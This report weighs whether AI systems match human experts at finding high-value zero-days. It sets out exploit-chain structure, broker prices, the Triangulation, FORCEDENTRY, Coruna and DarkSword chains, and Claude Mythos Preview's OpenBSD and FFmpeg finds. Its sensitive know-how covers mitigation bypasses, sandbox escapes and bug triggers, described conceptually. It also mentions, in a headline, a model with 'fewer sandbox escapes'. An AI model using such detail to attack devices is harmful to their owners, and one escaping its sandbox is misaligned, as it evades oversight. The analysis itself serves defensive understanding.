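# Can AI match human experts at finding the most valuable zero-day vulnerabilities?

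## What makes a zero-day valuable, and what it would mean to match an expert

Vulnerability research is the search for flaws in software and hardware that an attacker could use to break their security. Software makers do it to repair their products, criminals and intelligence agencies do it to get into other people's devices, and a small industry does it to sell the results. Most of the flaws they find sell for little or nothing. A few can form part of an attack on a well-defended device such as an iPhone, and buyers publicly offer millions of dollars for a complete attack of that kind. Until recently, only a few specialist teams could build one. AI systems now find many flaws and sometimes write the attacks too. Whether they match those teams depends a good deal on what "valuable" and "match" mean.

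### From a flaw to control of a phone

A vulnerability is a zero-day as long as the maker of the product does not know about it and so has no fix. Once the flaw is public or patched, it is an n-day. An n-day still works against any device whose owner has not updated, and many owners don't update promptly. A quarter of iPhones were not running iOS 26 seven months after its release, according to *The History of iOS Exploits*, Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki's analysis for the mobile security company iVerify. Publicly known flaws usually get a CVE, a numbered entry in a public catalogue.

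To use a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, a working program or input that takes advantage of it. Many exploits rely on memory corruption, a class of bug in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should use. Such a bug often just crashes the program, but with enough care an attacker can sometimes turn it into a primitive, a basic capability such as reading or writing memory at an address they choose, and build the rest of the exploit on that.

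A single exploit rarely gives an attacker full control of a modern phone. Suppose the victim opens a malicious page in Safari and the attacker takes over the process that draws the page. That process runs in a sandbox, which restricts its access to the rest of the device. To escape, the attacker needs a second flaw, in a component that the sandboxed process is still allowed to contact. The attacker must then take over the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else. Going from limited rights to full control is called privilege escalation, and it usually takes a further flaw.

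Each layer also has mitigations, defences that make bugs harder to exploit without removing them. One shuffles the layout of memory so that the attacker does not know where things are. Another, pointer authentication, attaches a cryptographic check to the addresses a program uses, so that an address the attacker has simply overwritten fails the check. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki write that Apple builds many of these mitigations into the chip and adds more every year (the latest is Memory Integrity Enforcement, on the iPhone 17). They write that bugs in iOS often look like bugs in Linux or Android but are far harder to exploit.

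An exploit chain is a sequence of exploits, each of which gets past one layer of defense. The iPhone chains that Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki analyze begin with memory access inside Safari. The attackers then bypass pointer authentication to run their own code there, escape the sandbox, and gain read and write access to kernel memory. They need every one of these steps to take control of the phone.

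### What buyers pay for

A high-value zero-day gives an attacker reliable control over a widely used, well-defended target, or supplies a scarce part of what that control requires. Prices are the nearest thing to a public measure of this value. Apple publishes the maximum rewards it pays researchers who report flaws to it. Brokers buy exploits to resell secretly, and one of them, Crowdfense, in the United Arab Emirates, publishes what it will pay. Trend Micro's *Edge Under Siege*, a study of attacks on network equipment, reproduces Crowdfense's price list from early 2026.

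| What the attacker gets | Apple's maximum, December 2026 | Crowdfense's offer, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel control of an iPhone with no action by the victim (zero-click) | $2,000,000 | $5,000,000 to $7,000,000 |
| Kernel control of an iPhone after the victim opens a page in Safari (one-click) | $1,000,000 | $2,500,000 to $3,500,000 |
| Privileged control of an iPhone, starting from a malicious app already on it | $500,000 | not listed |
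| Control outside Safari's sandbox, short of the kernel | $300,000 | not listed |
| Code running inside Safari's page process and nowhere else | $10,000 | not listed |

A browser crash alone ranks below the bottom row of the table. Apple warns researchers that "not every crash is exploitable," and it generally pays nothing for the most common harmless types. It may pay $1,000 for low-impact issues that it fixes anyway. Apple therefore values a full zero-click chain at 200 times as much as a working exploit confined to the browser on the same phone, and 2,000 times as much as a minor bug. Bonuses for bypassing Lockdown Mode, an optional hardened setting, and for finding flaws in test versions of the software can raise the top reward to $5 million.

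The figures are maximum offers that become outdated, and nobody publishes actual sale prices. SecurityWeek reported that when the Russian broker Operation Zero advertised $20 million for phone exploit chains in 2023, its chief executive suggested that competitors were paying more than their public list prices. Crowdfense's top price for a zero-click attack was $3 million in 2019, according to Security Affairs, which adds that the company prices partial chains in proportion.

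Still, the lists make it fairly clear that buyers care about an attack's target and its reach. An app that escapes its sandbox and accesses sensitive data earns up to $100,000 on an iPhone, while a sandbox escape that works only on a Mac earns $5,000. Crowdfense offers $1.5 million for a full chain against Chrome on a desktop computer and $300,000 for one against Firefox. Reach depends on what the attack requires. A zero-click attack needs no mistake from the victim, a one-click attack needs one, and a local attack needs an existing foothold on the device. The need for a foothold helps explain why Crowdfense pays only $100,000 for privilege escalation on Windows or Linux.

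Reliability also affects an exploit's value, though this is harder to see in a price list. An exploit that fails half the time may crash the target's phone and reveal the operation. Apple pays its full rewards only for exploits that work against current hardware and software. When it raised the rewards in late 2025, Apple said the policy favoured verifiable exploits over theoretical vulnerabilities and chains over single exploits.

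Secrecy may account for the largest price gaps. At Pwn2Own, the hacking contest that Trend Micro's bounty programme runs, a full phone chain earned $150,000 to $250,000, and the contestants' findings go to the manufacturer for repair. Trend Micro puts Crowdfense's price for a chain that stays secret at 20 to 40 times as much. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a one‑click iOS exploit* (2026) records a much lower price on a criminal forum in April 2026, where a seller asked $50,000 for a one-click Safari exploit covering iOS 18 to 18.7. That is a small fraction of Crowdfense's price for a Safari chain. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) had publicly described a real iPhone chain four weeks earlier, so what the seller was offering was probably not secret.

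AI directly affects the price of zero-days through their scarcity. Claudia d'Antoine of Margin Research, a New York security firm, argues that some zero-days are no longer worth full price. If a flaw lies in code that AI models already search heavily, a buyer has to assume that someone else will find it soon. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) calls such a flaw a "half-day". The manufacturer still does not know about it, but its remaining life is short and uncertain.

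### Severity, number and age are poor substitutes

News reports about AI and security tend to give other figures, and none of them tracks value very well.

A 2025 flaw in Ivanti Connect Secure, a gateway through which employees reach company networks, scored 9.0 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. It let an outsider run code on the device without logging in. Crowdfense publishes no price for Ivanti flaws, but it offers $100,000 for comparable access to a Cisco or Fortinet device, at most a fiftieth of its price for an iPhone zero-click. Trend Micro thinks the market underprices flaws in such equipment, since attackers have used a single exploit of this kind against hundreds of victims. That seems right, and it means price reflects difficulty and demand more than harm. Difficulty is the relevant part for comparing AI with the best human specialists.

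The number of vulnerabilities found is also a poor guide to their value. Researchers and companies disclosed 5,045 vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Google figures in Mascellino (2026), *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*. Attackers exploited about 18 a month. Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had probably found allowed remote code execution (running an attacker's code on a machine from a distance), against 26% of the rest. Google's analysts rated 58% of the AI finds medium-risk and 39% low-risk, against 28% and 69% of the others, which leaves about 3% of each group for any higher rating. On these figures, AI has shifted the mix from low to medium risk but has not increased the share of higher-risk flaws, even though its finds more often allow remote code execution. People may account for much of that shift, since Google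 attributes it largely to researchers pointing their AI agents at critical infrastructure.

A high volume of reports can even be a drawback. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) reported that by August 2026 Apple had capped the number of bounty reports a researcher could have open, because unvalidated AI findings were filling its review queue.

A buyer pays for what a flaw gives access to and how long it will stay secret from now on, not for its age. Surviving for twenty years makes a flaw newsworthy and is some evidence that it was hard to see, but it may also mean that nobody looked. Long survival isn't unusual. The policy institute RAND obtained data on more than 200 zero-days from 2002 to 2016 and put their average life expectancy at 6.9 years, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). Mitigations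 can also make an old bug useless without anyone fixing it. Ablon, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, her slides on the RAND study, notes that defences introduced around 2007 changed which type of memory overflow attackers exploited.

### The expert's work in five stages

An expert first chooses where to look. A phone contains far more code than anyone can read, and an attacker can't reach most of it. The expert looks for components that take input from outside, or that a sandboxed process can contact, and that other people haven't already searched thoroughly. On iOS, many of these are closed-source and change often, so the expert may have to reconstruct how they work before looking for bugs.

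The next step is to find a flaw. Some researchers read code for broken assumptions, while others rely on fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watching for crashes.

The third stage is confirming that the bug is real. A suspicious line of code may be unreachable, or an earlier check may make it harmless. For memory errors, researchers can automate confirmation with a crash oracle such as AddressSanitizer. They run the program on the suspect input, and the tool detects whether the program accessed memory it should not. The reports that overwhelmed Apple's queue had skipped this stage.

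Fourth, the expert turns the flaw into a primitive. Apple distinguishes three levels of control. At the lowest, the attacker sets the value in a register, one of the processor's small internal storage slots. At the second, the attacker reads or writes memory at a chosen address, and at the highest, the attacker runs their own code. Apple has built random test values into its systems so that researchers can prove which level an exploit reaches. *ExploitBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents, also grades with automatic checks and gives no credit for an agent's own claim of success.

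The last step is to combine the primitives into a chain that escapes the sandbox, gets into the kernel, bypasses the mitigations, and works reliably enough to use. The parts have to work together, so a kernel flaw is no help in a Safari chain if the attacker cannot reach it from where the sandbox escape leaves them.

### Four senses of "match"

Someone who says that AI matches human experts at this work could mean any of four things.

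1. It finds the same kinds of bug, for instance memory corruption in a browser engine.
2. It finds them at lower cost, counting the failed runs and the human hours spent sorting its output.
3. It finds the rarest kinds, the high-value zero-days of the price lists.
4. It does all five stages without expert help, so that no specialist picks the target, rescues a stuck attempt or supplies a missing technique.

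Evidence on cost is the easiest to find. Xint, a company that sells AI bug-finding, tested generally available models on a critical zero-day in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports that the best model at first ran for 25 hours and cost $350 without finding the flaw. In July 2026 a model found it for $43, and by September one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. The drop is striking, even allowing for Xint's commercial interest in reporting it. But Xint already knew that V8 contained a critical flaw, so the models largely didn't have to choose where to look, and the price covers only finding the bug, not writing an exploit for it.

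If AI systems learn to find a certain kind of flaw cheaply, flaws of that kind stop being rare, become d'Antoine's half-days, and drop in price. If we used the new price to judge AI, it would never seem to find anything valuable, so the fair test is what a flaw was worth before AI could find it.

Requiring an AI system to work without help is a stricter test than "match an expert" suggests, because few human experts could pass it. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki say a lone researcher is now unlikely to find an entire iPhone exploit chain, and they name Linus Henze as the last person known to have done so and published it. Specialists work in teams, buy parts from one another and reuse techniques that their employers keep private. An AI system that needed a person for one of five stages might still do more of the chain than most individual professionals.

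### Passing one test and failing another

Much of the disagreement about AI's abilities comes from tests that begin and end at different stages. KEX-bench, the benchmark in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), has 45 tasks built on 40 known vulnerabilities in the Linux and Windows kernels. The agent has to produce a specific primitive, and a program checks that it has done so rather than merely caused a crash. Agents have solved tasks in all five categories of primitive. This is strong evidence about the fourth stage, but it doesn't show whether agents can do the first two, since the flaws were known beforehand. *ExploitGym* (2026) also starts from an existing vulnerability, but the agent must go further by running unauthorized code and retrieving a secret it could not otherwise reach.

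Even neighbouring stages require different skills, so an agent that can crash a program may not be able to exploit it. *CyberBinGym* (2026) tested whether agents could work from software patches to exploits. At least one agent solved each of 22 tasks, so those tasks were certainly solvable. Of those 22, OpenAI's Codex got no further than a crash on 2, Anthropic's Claude on 13 and the Chinese model Kimi on 17. A test that counted crashes would have scored all of these attempts as successes.

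In one of Kimi's failures, for example, the agent reproduced the memory corruption, looked at what it could overwrite, and concluded that nothing useful was within range. On another task, the first error was a read from memory that the program had already released. The agent kept following the damaged memory and found that a later step gave it a write it could control, which was enough to complete the attack. An agent that stopped at the read and reported a harmless crash would have underestimated the bug.

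On the iPhone, models have been held back by a lack of knowledge as much as a lack of skill. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki write in *How Leaked Exploit Chains Fueled the Age of AI-Accelerated iOS Attacks* that "bugs are not exploits." Large parts of iOS are open source, so a model can search them for flaws much as it would search any other code. But the companies that knew how to get past Apple's mitigations kept their methods secret, so models had nothing to learn from. In 2026, two complete exploit chains leaked, including the techniques for getting past those mitigations.

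## iPhone exploit chains built by human experts

Outsiders learn how the best iPhone exploits work mainly when researchers catch one in use and analyze it. A handful of cases since 2021 give a fairly detailed picture of what specialist teams can do. The teams behind two of the best documented, Operation Triangulation and FORCEDENTRY, worked before AI models could help much, so these two cases are the clearest evidence of human skill without AI.

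### Operation Triangulation

Operation Triangulation was a spying campaign against iPhones that the Russian security company Kaspersky exposed in 2023. Kaspersky could analyse the attack because it had hit several Kaspersky employees' phones, according to iTnews' *"Forgotten" debugging registers enabled Triangulation exploit against iPhones*. The zero-click attack worked on iOS versions up to 16.2. Kaspersky's Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023) count four zero-days in the chain and call it the most sophisticated they have seen. Kaspersky had already found more than thirty zero-days in real attacks on various companies' products.

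The attack began with an iMessage attachment, which the phone processed without showing the victim anything. The attachment exploited a flaw in an undocumented, Apple-only font instruction that had existed since the early 1990s. This let the attackers run an exploit of about 11,000 lines of JavaScript, most of which read and altered the memory of Apple's JavaScript engine and the kernel. The exploit used a debugging feature in the engine to access memory and call system functions. On newer phones, it also bypassed pointer authentication. A second zero-day, in the way the kernel maps memory, then let the attackers read and write the phone's entire physical memory.

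On many computers, that would have been enough. Recent iPhones also have a Page Protection Layer, which guards the most sensitive parts of kernel memory even against someone who can write to the rest. The attackers bypassed it using hardware registers that Apple's A12 to A16 processors contain but Apple's own software does not use. When the attackers sent these registers some data, a destination and a matching check value, the hardware wrote the data into protected memory.

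Larin could not find out how anyone would have known about this feature. He searched the files that describe the phone's hardware to its software, Apple's published source code, the kernel and the firmware, and found no reference to the registers. He guessed from nearby addresses that the registers belonged to the graphics coprocessor. The coprocessor crashed when he tried to access them, which supported the guess. The check value depended on a table of numbers that he could not find in any other software. In January 2024 the hardware hacker Hector Martin recognised the calculation as an error-correcting code, which suggests that the feature gives direct access to the chip's cache and that engineers once used it for testing.

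Martin's discovery makes it a little more plausible that the attackers found the feature by experiment. They still needed to know that it existed, where all the registers were, what each one did and in what order to use them. Larin and colleagues leave open whether the attackers worked all this out or somebody revealed it by mistake. This matters for any comparison with AI because skill at analysing software alone would not have led to a feature that no software used.

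Once they controlled the kernel, the attackers checked whether the phone belonged to a target before installing their spyware. They erased the traces of the exploit, opened Safari invisibly and sent it to a web page that ran the check. If the phone was a target's, the page delivered a Safari exploit, which used the fourth zero-day, and then a second kernel exploit. It used the same two flaws as the first kernel exploit, but nearly all of the code was different. More than one author probably worked on the operation, and perhaps more than one team.

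### FORCEDENTRY

The FORCEDENTRY exploit, which also arrived through iMessage, shows a different kind of ingenuity. In *FORCEDENTRY*, Marczak, Scott-Railton and colleagues (2021) report finding it on the phone of a Saudi activist targeted with Pegasus, the spyware of the Israeli company NSO Group. It came as a PDF with a file name ending in ".gif". Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero, explain that Apple's software ignored the name and opened the file as a PDF. The file contained an image in JBIG2, a 1990s format for scanned black-and-white pages. The JBIG2 decoder had an integer overflow, in which a number grows too large for its storage and wraps round to a small one. This let the attackers read and write memory outside the image. To go further, they had to search that memory and do arithmetic on what they found. An attacker in a browser would do this in JavaScript, but the decoder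 couldn't run scripts and could only combine pixels with simple logical operations. NSO's engineers used more than 70,000 drawing commands to build a small computer out of those operations, with registers and a 64-bit adder, and ran the next part of the attack on it.

In a second analysis, Beer and Groß (2022) show that the attackers then escaped the sandbox without corrupting memory. The attackers combined ordinary iOS features to make a process outside the sandbox carry out instructions they had sent it. Beer and Groß write that it is unclear where the features end and the vulnerabilities begin. Pointer authentication did not stop the escape, and neither would memory tagging, the kind of hardware check on which Apple later built Memory Integrity Enforcement. A crash oracle would not have helped find the escape, because it caused no crash.

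### Coruna and DarkSword

In March 2026 Google published accounts of two newer sets of iPhone exploits, both of which had passed among several parties. Attacks using either set start when the victim opens a web page.

The older set is a kit that its developers apparently called Coruna. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) counts 23 exploits in the kit, which make up five full chains and cover iOS 13.0 (September 2019) through iOS 17.2.1 (December 2023). The kit identifies the phone's model and iOS version, then loads the parts that fit.

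| What the exploit does | Number in Coruna | iOS versions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and writes memory in Safari's page process | 5 | 13 to 17.2.1 |
| Gets past pointer authentication in that process | 5 | 13 to 17.2.1 |
| Escapes Safari's sandbox | 2 | 16.0 to 16.6.1 |
| Gains kernel privileges, or leaks information needed for that | 6 | 13 to 17.2.1 |
| Gets past the Page Protection Layer | 5 | 13 to 17.4 |

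Each of the five browser exploits covers a range of iOS versions that ends just before the release that fixed its flaw, and there are no gaps between the ranges. Whoever supplied the kit seems to have found a replacement every time Apple fixed a flaw, for more than four years. Two of the other exploits use flaws from Operation Triangulation, including the one that depends on the hidden hardware registers. Google describes the framework around the exploits as extremely well engineered and says the most advanced parts use previously unpublished techniques.

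Google first saw parts of Coruna in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it. That summer a suspected Russian espionage group planted it on Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year criminals in China had put it on many fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency. At least once they deployed the debug version by mistake, which exposed all the exploits and their code names. It is unclear how the kit got from one user to the next. Apple had patched all the flaws by the time Google saw Coruna in use, according to Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026), so the kit was by then a collection of n-days, although attackers had used some of the flaws as zero-days in earlier campaigns.

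DarkSword is newer and works only on iOS 18.4 to 18.7, but hundreds of millions of iPhones run iOS 18, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers discover zero-day DarkSword exploit chain in iOS 18* (2026). It uses six flaws, three of which attackers exploited as zero-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes the chain as follows.

1. A flaw in Safari's JavaScript engine gives the attacker memory access in the page process. DarkSword has two of these, for different versions of iOS.
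2. A flaw in dyld, the component that loads programs and their libraries, gets past pointer authentication, so the attacker can run code of their own.
3. A flaw in the graphics library ANGLE takes the attacker from the page process into Safari's graphics process, which has more privileges.
4. A memory-management flaw in the kernel takes them from there into a media service with wider permissions.
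5. A second kernel flaw, which depends on precise timing, gives them read and write access to kernel memory.

Attacking any one phone therefore takes five of the six flaws. DarkSword's developers avoided needing an additional flaw by writing everything in JavaScript, including the spyware. iOS refuses to run ordinary programs that lack an approved signature, and attackers usually need another flaw to get around that restriction, but DarkSword never runs such a program. Google notes that this approach takes more skill in other ways, since the developers had to connect JavaScript to parts of the system that it doesn't normally interact with.

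Several groups have used DarkSword since at least November 2025. One lured people in Saudi Arabia to a fake Snapchat page. Google linked attacks in Turkey and Malaysia to PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company, and its customers. The suspected Russian group that had used Coruna also used DarkSword, again on Ukrainian websites. Some of these groups handled it clumsily. The group behind the Snapchat page ran a loader that sent some phones the exploit for the wrong version of iOS. The Russian group's code contained a comment suggesting that its author did not know whether one of the settings was still necessary. The number of groups using DarkSword is therefore weak evidence of how many teams could have built it.

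### The zero-days Apple patched in 2026

Apple fixes far more flaws than attackers are known to use. Its July 2026 updates fixed 187 flaws, and Apple marked none of them as exploited, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *Apple Patches Everything (July 2026)* (2026). By late September, Apple had patched only two zero-days that year after reports of sophisticated targeted attacks, according to Fadilpašić's *Apple patches CoreGraphics zero-day used in 'extremely sophisticated' targeted attacks on iOS* (2026).

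The first, CVE-2026-20700, is the dyld flaw in DarkSword. Apple fixed it in iOS 26.3 in February. The official description in NIST's *CVE-2026-20700* (2026) says that an attacker "with memory write capability" may be able to run code, so an attacker needs another flaw before this one is useful. Apple's description says only that the reported attack was on versions before iOS 26, although *Apple patches decade-old iOS zero-day exploited in the wild* reports that the flaw affects every version of iOS since 1.0. Even if the bug is that old, it had no pointer authentication to bypass for about its first decade, because Apple introduced that protection only in 2018.

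The second, CVE-2026-86950, is in CoreGraphics, the drawing library that NSO attacked with FORCEDENTRY. A malicious file can make the library write outside its memory, which may let the attacker run code. Meta's product security team reported it, and Apple released a fix on 28 September. Apple said someone may have used the flaw against specific people on versions before iOS 27. The Hacker News' *Apple Patches CoreGraphics Flaw Possibly Exploited in Targeted Attacks* (2026) notes that Apple did not say how many people were targeted, whether the attacks succeeded or when they began. On 29 September, the American cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaw as exploited and set a 2 October deadline for dealing with it, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-86950* (2026).

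A public demonstration followed in October. It triggers a controlled write outside the intended memory but stops short of running code, according to The Hacker News' *Apple CoreGraphics PoC Emerges as WhatsApp PDF Checks Hint at Possible Delivery* (2026). Based on WhatsApp's checks on PDF files, the article suggests that the attackers may have sent the file through WhatsApp. Meta's role in reporting the flaw is consistent with this, since Meta owns WhatsApp, but doesn't prove it. Apple's notice does not mention the other flaws a full chain would have needed.

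### Where the difficulty lies

The bugs were often unremarkable. The FORCEDENTRY flaw and the main kernel flaw in Triangulation were both integer overflows, which any textbook on software security covers. The JBIG2 decoder came from Xpdf, a PDF viewer whose source code, including the faulty lines, was freely available. NSO's engineers had noticed that a text message could reach this code because Apple's software ignored a file's name when deciding how to open it. According to Beer and Groß, this trick exposed more than 20 image formats and probably hundreds of thousands of lines of code to anyone who could send an iMessage. The engineers then found a way to perform computations inside the decoder, which had no built-in means of running programs. An AI system that found the same overflow in Xpdf would have done what was probably the easiest part of their work.

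Other parts of the chains had little or no public documentation. Apple had documented neither the font instruction nor the hardware registers used in Triangulation. Coruna's five bypasses of pointer authentication had no CVE numbers when Google described them, and Google could not say which versions of iOS had fixed them. Six of the kit's other exploits also lacked CVE numbers, so Google could not match nearly half of the kit's parts to entries in the public catalogue. An outsider, human or AI, would have to rediscover much of this information.

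A usable chain also has to work on phones that its builders don't control. Triangulation's hardware trick needed different settings for each of five chip generations, and the exploit also supported older iPhones. DarkSword's developers had to add a new set of memory locations to make their browser exploit work on iOS 18.7. Adapting an exploit to different phones and software versions is probably less interesting than finding the flaw, and a demonstration on a single phone can skip most of it.

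The team must also have every link in the chain working at the same time. Apple can break a chain by fixing any link, and the team must then find a replacement while the other links still work. This also makes a single discovery hard to value. If an AI system discovers a bypass like the one in dyld, it may have found the only part a well-equipped team lacks, even though the bypass is useless without the other links.

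### Limits of the human standard

Researchers can only study the attacks they catch, and attackers work hard to leave no evidence. FORCEDENTRY deleted the file that had delivered it. Two of the three spyware programs that Google found with DarkSword delete crash reports. Kaspersky noticed Triangulation partly because an empty attachment folder had changed seconds before a suspicious process ran, according to its research site, Securelist. According to Malpedia, a malware catalogue, the group responsible had been active since at least 2019, about four years before Kaspersky exposed it. Better chains may well exist undetected. Even when researchers catch a chain, they may not see all of it. Beer and Groß could follow FORCEDENTRY only until it downloaded its next stage from the attackers' server.

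The cost of building these chains is also secret. Google's and Kaspersky's analyses do not cover how many people worked on a chain, how long they took, or how many attempts failed. Brokers' price lists show what a buyer might pay for a chain, not what it cost to build. Anyone who claims that AI can build an iPhone chain more cheaply than people can is therefore comparing a known cost for the AI with a guess at the cost for people.

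It is also unclear whether the recent cases are purely human work. Coruna's exploits target versions of iOS from 2023 and earlier, and Google Threat Intelligence Group describes their documentation as written in native English. Google also found comments that look as if a language model wrote them, but these were in the cryptocurrency-stealing program that the Chinese criminals delivered with the kit, so they aren't evidence of who or what wrote the exploits. DarkSword is harder to judge because a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) refers to "evidence of artificial intelligence-assisted design" in it, while Google's technical analysis does not mention AI. iOS 18.7 came out only in September 2025, so DarkSword's developers could have had help from capable models for at least the latest part of their work, but nobody outside the team knows whether they did.

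## Claude Mythos Preview's search of OpenBSD and FFmpeg

Claude Mythos Preview's share of the work is much clearer, though most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that built it. Anthropic announced the general-purpose model on 7 April 2026. It gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing, so that they could start repairing their software before similar models became widely available. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, describes how Anthropic's researchers spent several weeks using the model to look for zero-days. The flaws they found include a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on.

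Anthropic has since released a successor, Mythos 5.2, which it says is better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). So the April results probably understate what the company's models can do now.

### How the search worked

The scaffold, the software around the model, was simple.

1. The researchers put the program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment without internet access.
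2. The model ranked the project's files from 1 to 5 by how likely each was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet might get a 5.
3. The researchers started a separate agent on each file, beginning with the highest ranks, so that hundreds of agents would not all find the same bug. A one-paragraph prompt asked each agent, in effect, to find a vulnerability in the program.
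4. Each agent read the code, guessed where it might fail and ran the program to test the guess. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a bug, with an input to demonstrate it.
5. AddressSanitizer, the crash oracle, confirmed whether a suspected memory error was real.
6. A final agent checked each report and filtered out bugs that were real but would affect almost nobody.
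7. Human contractors checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the people who maintain the software.

People therefore chose which projects to search, but the model chose where to look within each one, found the flaws and confirmed most of them. Carlini and colleagues write that almost all the finds needed no human help after the first prompt. Becker and Martin (2026), in *You Don't Need Mythos. You Need a System*, object that a team of 21 expert researchers picked the targets, designed the search and managed the results. Both work for Theori, the company behind Xint, so they have an interest in stressing the work around the model, but they are right that there was a lot of it.

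The researchers used zero-days as the test because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody has published. They concentrated on memory corruption, partly because a crash oracle can show whether such a bug is real. The model also found logic flaws, in which a program breaks its own security rules without misusing memory, but the researchers had no comparable automatic check for these. The sandbox escape in FORCEDENTRY was closer to a logic flaw, so this search method is weakest for some of the work iPhone specialists do best.

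### The OpenBSD flaw

TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, numbers the data it sends so that the receiver can acknowledge it. If some data goes missing, an option called SACK lets the receiver acknowledge the data that arrived after the gap, so the sender repeats only the missing part. OpenBSD added SACK in 1998. Its kernel keeps a list of holes, the ranges that the receiver has not yet acknowledged. When an acknowledgement arrives, the kernel deletes any hole that it fills. If the acknowledgement reveals a new gap, the kernel adds a hole to the end of the list.

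The kernel checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start. This omission is usually harmless, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

A second mistake was also harmless unless someone could trigger it. If a single acknowledgement deleted the only hole and also added a new one, the kernel would try to attach the new hole to an entry that no longer existed, write to an invalid address and crash. This looks impossible, because the acknowledged range has to start at or before the hole to delete it, but adding a new hole requires the range to start after the highest byte acknowledged so far, which lies beyond the existing hole.

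Integer overflow makes this possible. TCP's sequence numbers run up to about 4.3 billion and then restart at zero, like the hours on a clock, so the kernel in effect decides which of two numbers comes first by going the shorter way round. If the hole is at 2 on a 12-hour clock and the highest acknowledged byte is at 4, a range that starts at 9 is five hours before the hole and five hours after the highest acknowledged byte, so it passes both tests. Genuine connections never use numbers so far apart, but the missing check let an attacker send such a range.

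Finding this vulnerability required seeing how three pieces of code interacted, because a reviewer could have approved each one separately. The missing check did no damage by itself, the crash looked unreachable, and the comparison gave the right answer for all genuine traffic.

Niels Provos, who committed the flawed code to OpenBSD in 1998, later reproduced the bug with the help of an older Claude model and described the work on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry. Because the crash depended on a difference of just two sequence numbers out of 4.3 billion, fuzzing was unlikely to find the right input by chance. But a fuzzer written for that one function isolated the trigger in seconds, so the hard part was suspecting the function.

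### The FFmpeg flaw

The FFmpeg bug is in the decoder for H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into one or more slices, and each slice into small blocks of pixels. To smooth the edge between two blocks, the decoder sometimes has to check whether both belong to the same slice, so it keeps a table of which slice each block belongs to.

Each entry in that table can hold a number only up to 65,535, but the counter that numbers the slices can go higher. FFmpeg initially fills the table with 65,535 as a marker for positions that no slice owns yet. Ordinary video has a handful of slices per frame and never gets near the limit. If an attacker makes a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice has the same number as the marker. The decoder then treats a position beyond the edge of the picture as a neighbour in the same slice, and writes outside its memory.

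The marker dates from 2003, and a reorganisation of the code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Again, each choice is ordinary by itself, and a reviewer would have to consider a video that nobody would normally make. Fuzzers had tested FFmpeg for years, but many fuzzers look for inputs that reach new code. Slice 65,535 passes through much the same code as slice 3, so a fuzzer gets little feedback as its inputs approach the bug. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues make a similar point about a bug that Claude Opus 4.6 found earlier in CGIF, a library for GIF images. Tests could cover every line and branch of that library and still miss the bug, because triggering it requires a very specific sequence of operations.

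Carlini's short fix to the decoder, recorded in the commit log of FFmpeg (2026), rejects any slice number that reaches the marker value.

### What the finds were worth

An attacker could use the OpenBSD flaw to crash a machine repeatedly over the network, but not to take control of it. OpenBSD's (2026) notice of 25 March describes it only as a way to crash the kernel. Plura, in *OpenBSD 7.9*, adds that the developers fixed it with three lines of code and labelled the patch a reliability fix. Plura also says that such an attack has probably never happened. The flaw could cause serious disruption, but it isn't a high-value zero-day.

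The FFmpeg flaw lets an attacker write a few bytes outside the intended memory. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic do not consider it critical and think it would be hard to exploit. Becker and Martin rate it 9.2 out of 10 and think an attacker could use it to run code under common settings. They list several conditions, though, including particular decoder options and a very large frame. Neither team has published an exploit. Anthropic's lower rating is easier to believe because the company had an incentive to make its own discovery sound serious.

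In the same search, the model found a more valuable flaw in FreeBSD, a relative of OpenBSD. The 17-year-old flaw, in the NFS file-sharing server, lets anyone on the internet take full control of the machine without logging in. Finding it and writing a working exploit took the model several hours, with no human help after the initial request. But FreeBSD was an unusually easy target, because the compiler's standard protection did not cover the memory in question and FreeBSD loads its kernel at a predictable address. The attack needed only one flaw, while DarkSword needs five to take over an iPhone.

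The model had less success with Linux. It found many memory errors in the kernel, some of which an attacker could trigger remotely, but several thousand scans produced no working remote exploit. It did build nearly a dozen exploits that chain two to four flaws to give an ordinary user of the machine full control. Carlini and colleagues report that one such chain took less than a day and cost under $2,000. The broker Crowdfense offers $100,000 for privilege escalation on Linux, but this chain would not have earned that price because it used publicly known flaws and needed a permission that most hardened machines don't grant.

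The most valuable results are the hardest to check. Carlini and colleagues write that the model found and exploited flaws in every major browser. In one case, researchers worked with it to build a web page that lets an attacker write to the kernel of a visitor's computer. The price of such an exploit depends heavily on the browser, but Anthropic did not name it because no fix existed yet. Instead, it published cryptographic hashes, short codes that it can later match to the original files. As Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, a hash shows that Anthropic had a particular file in April but not what the file contained.

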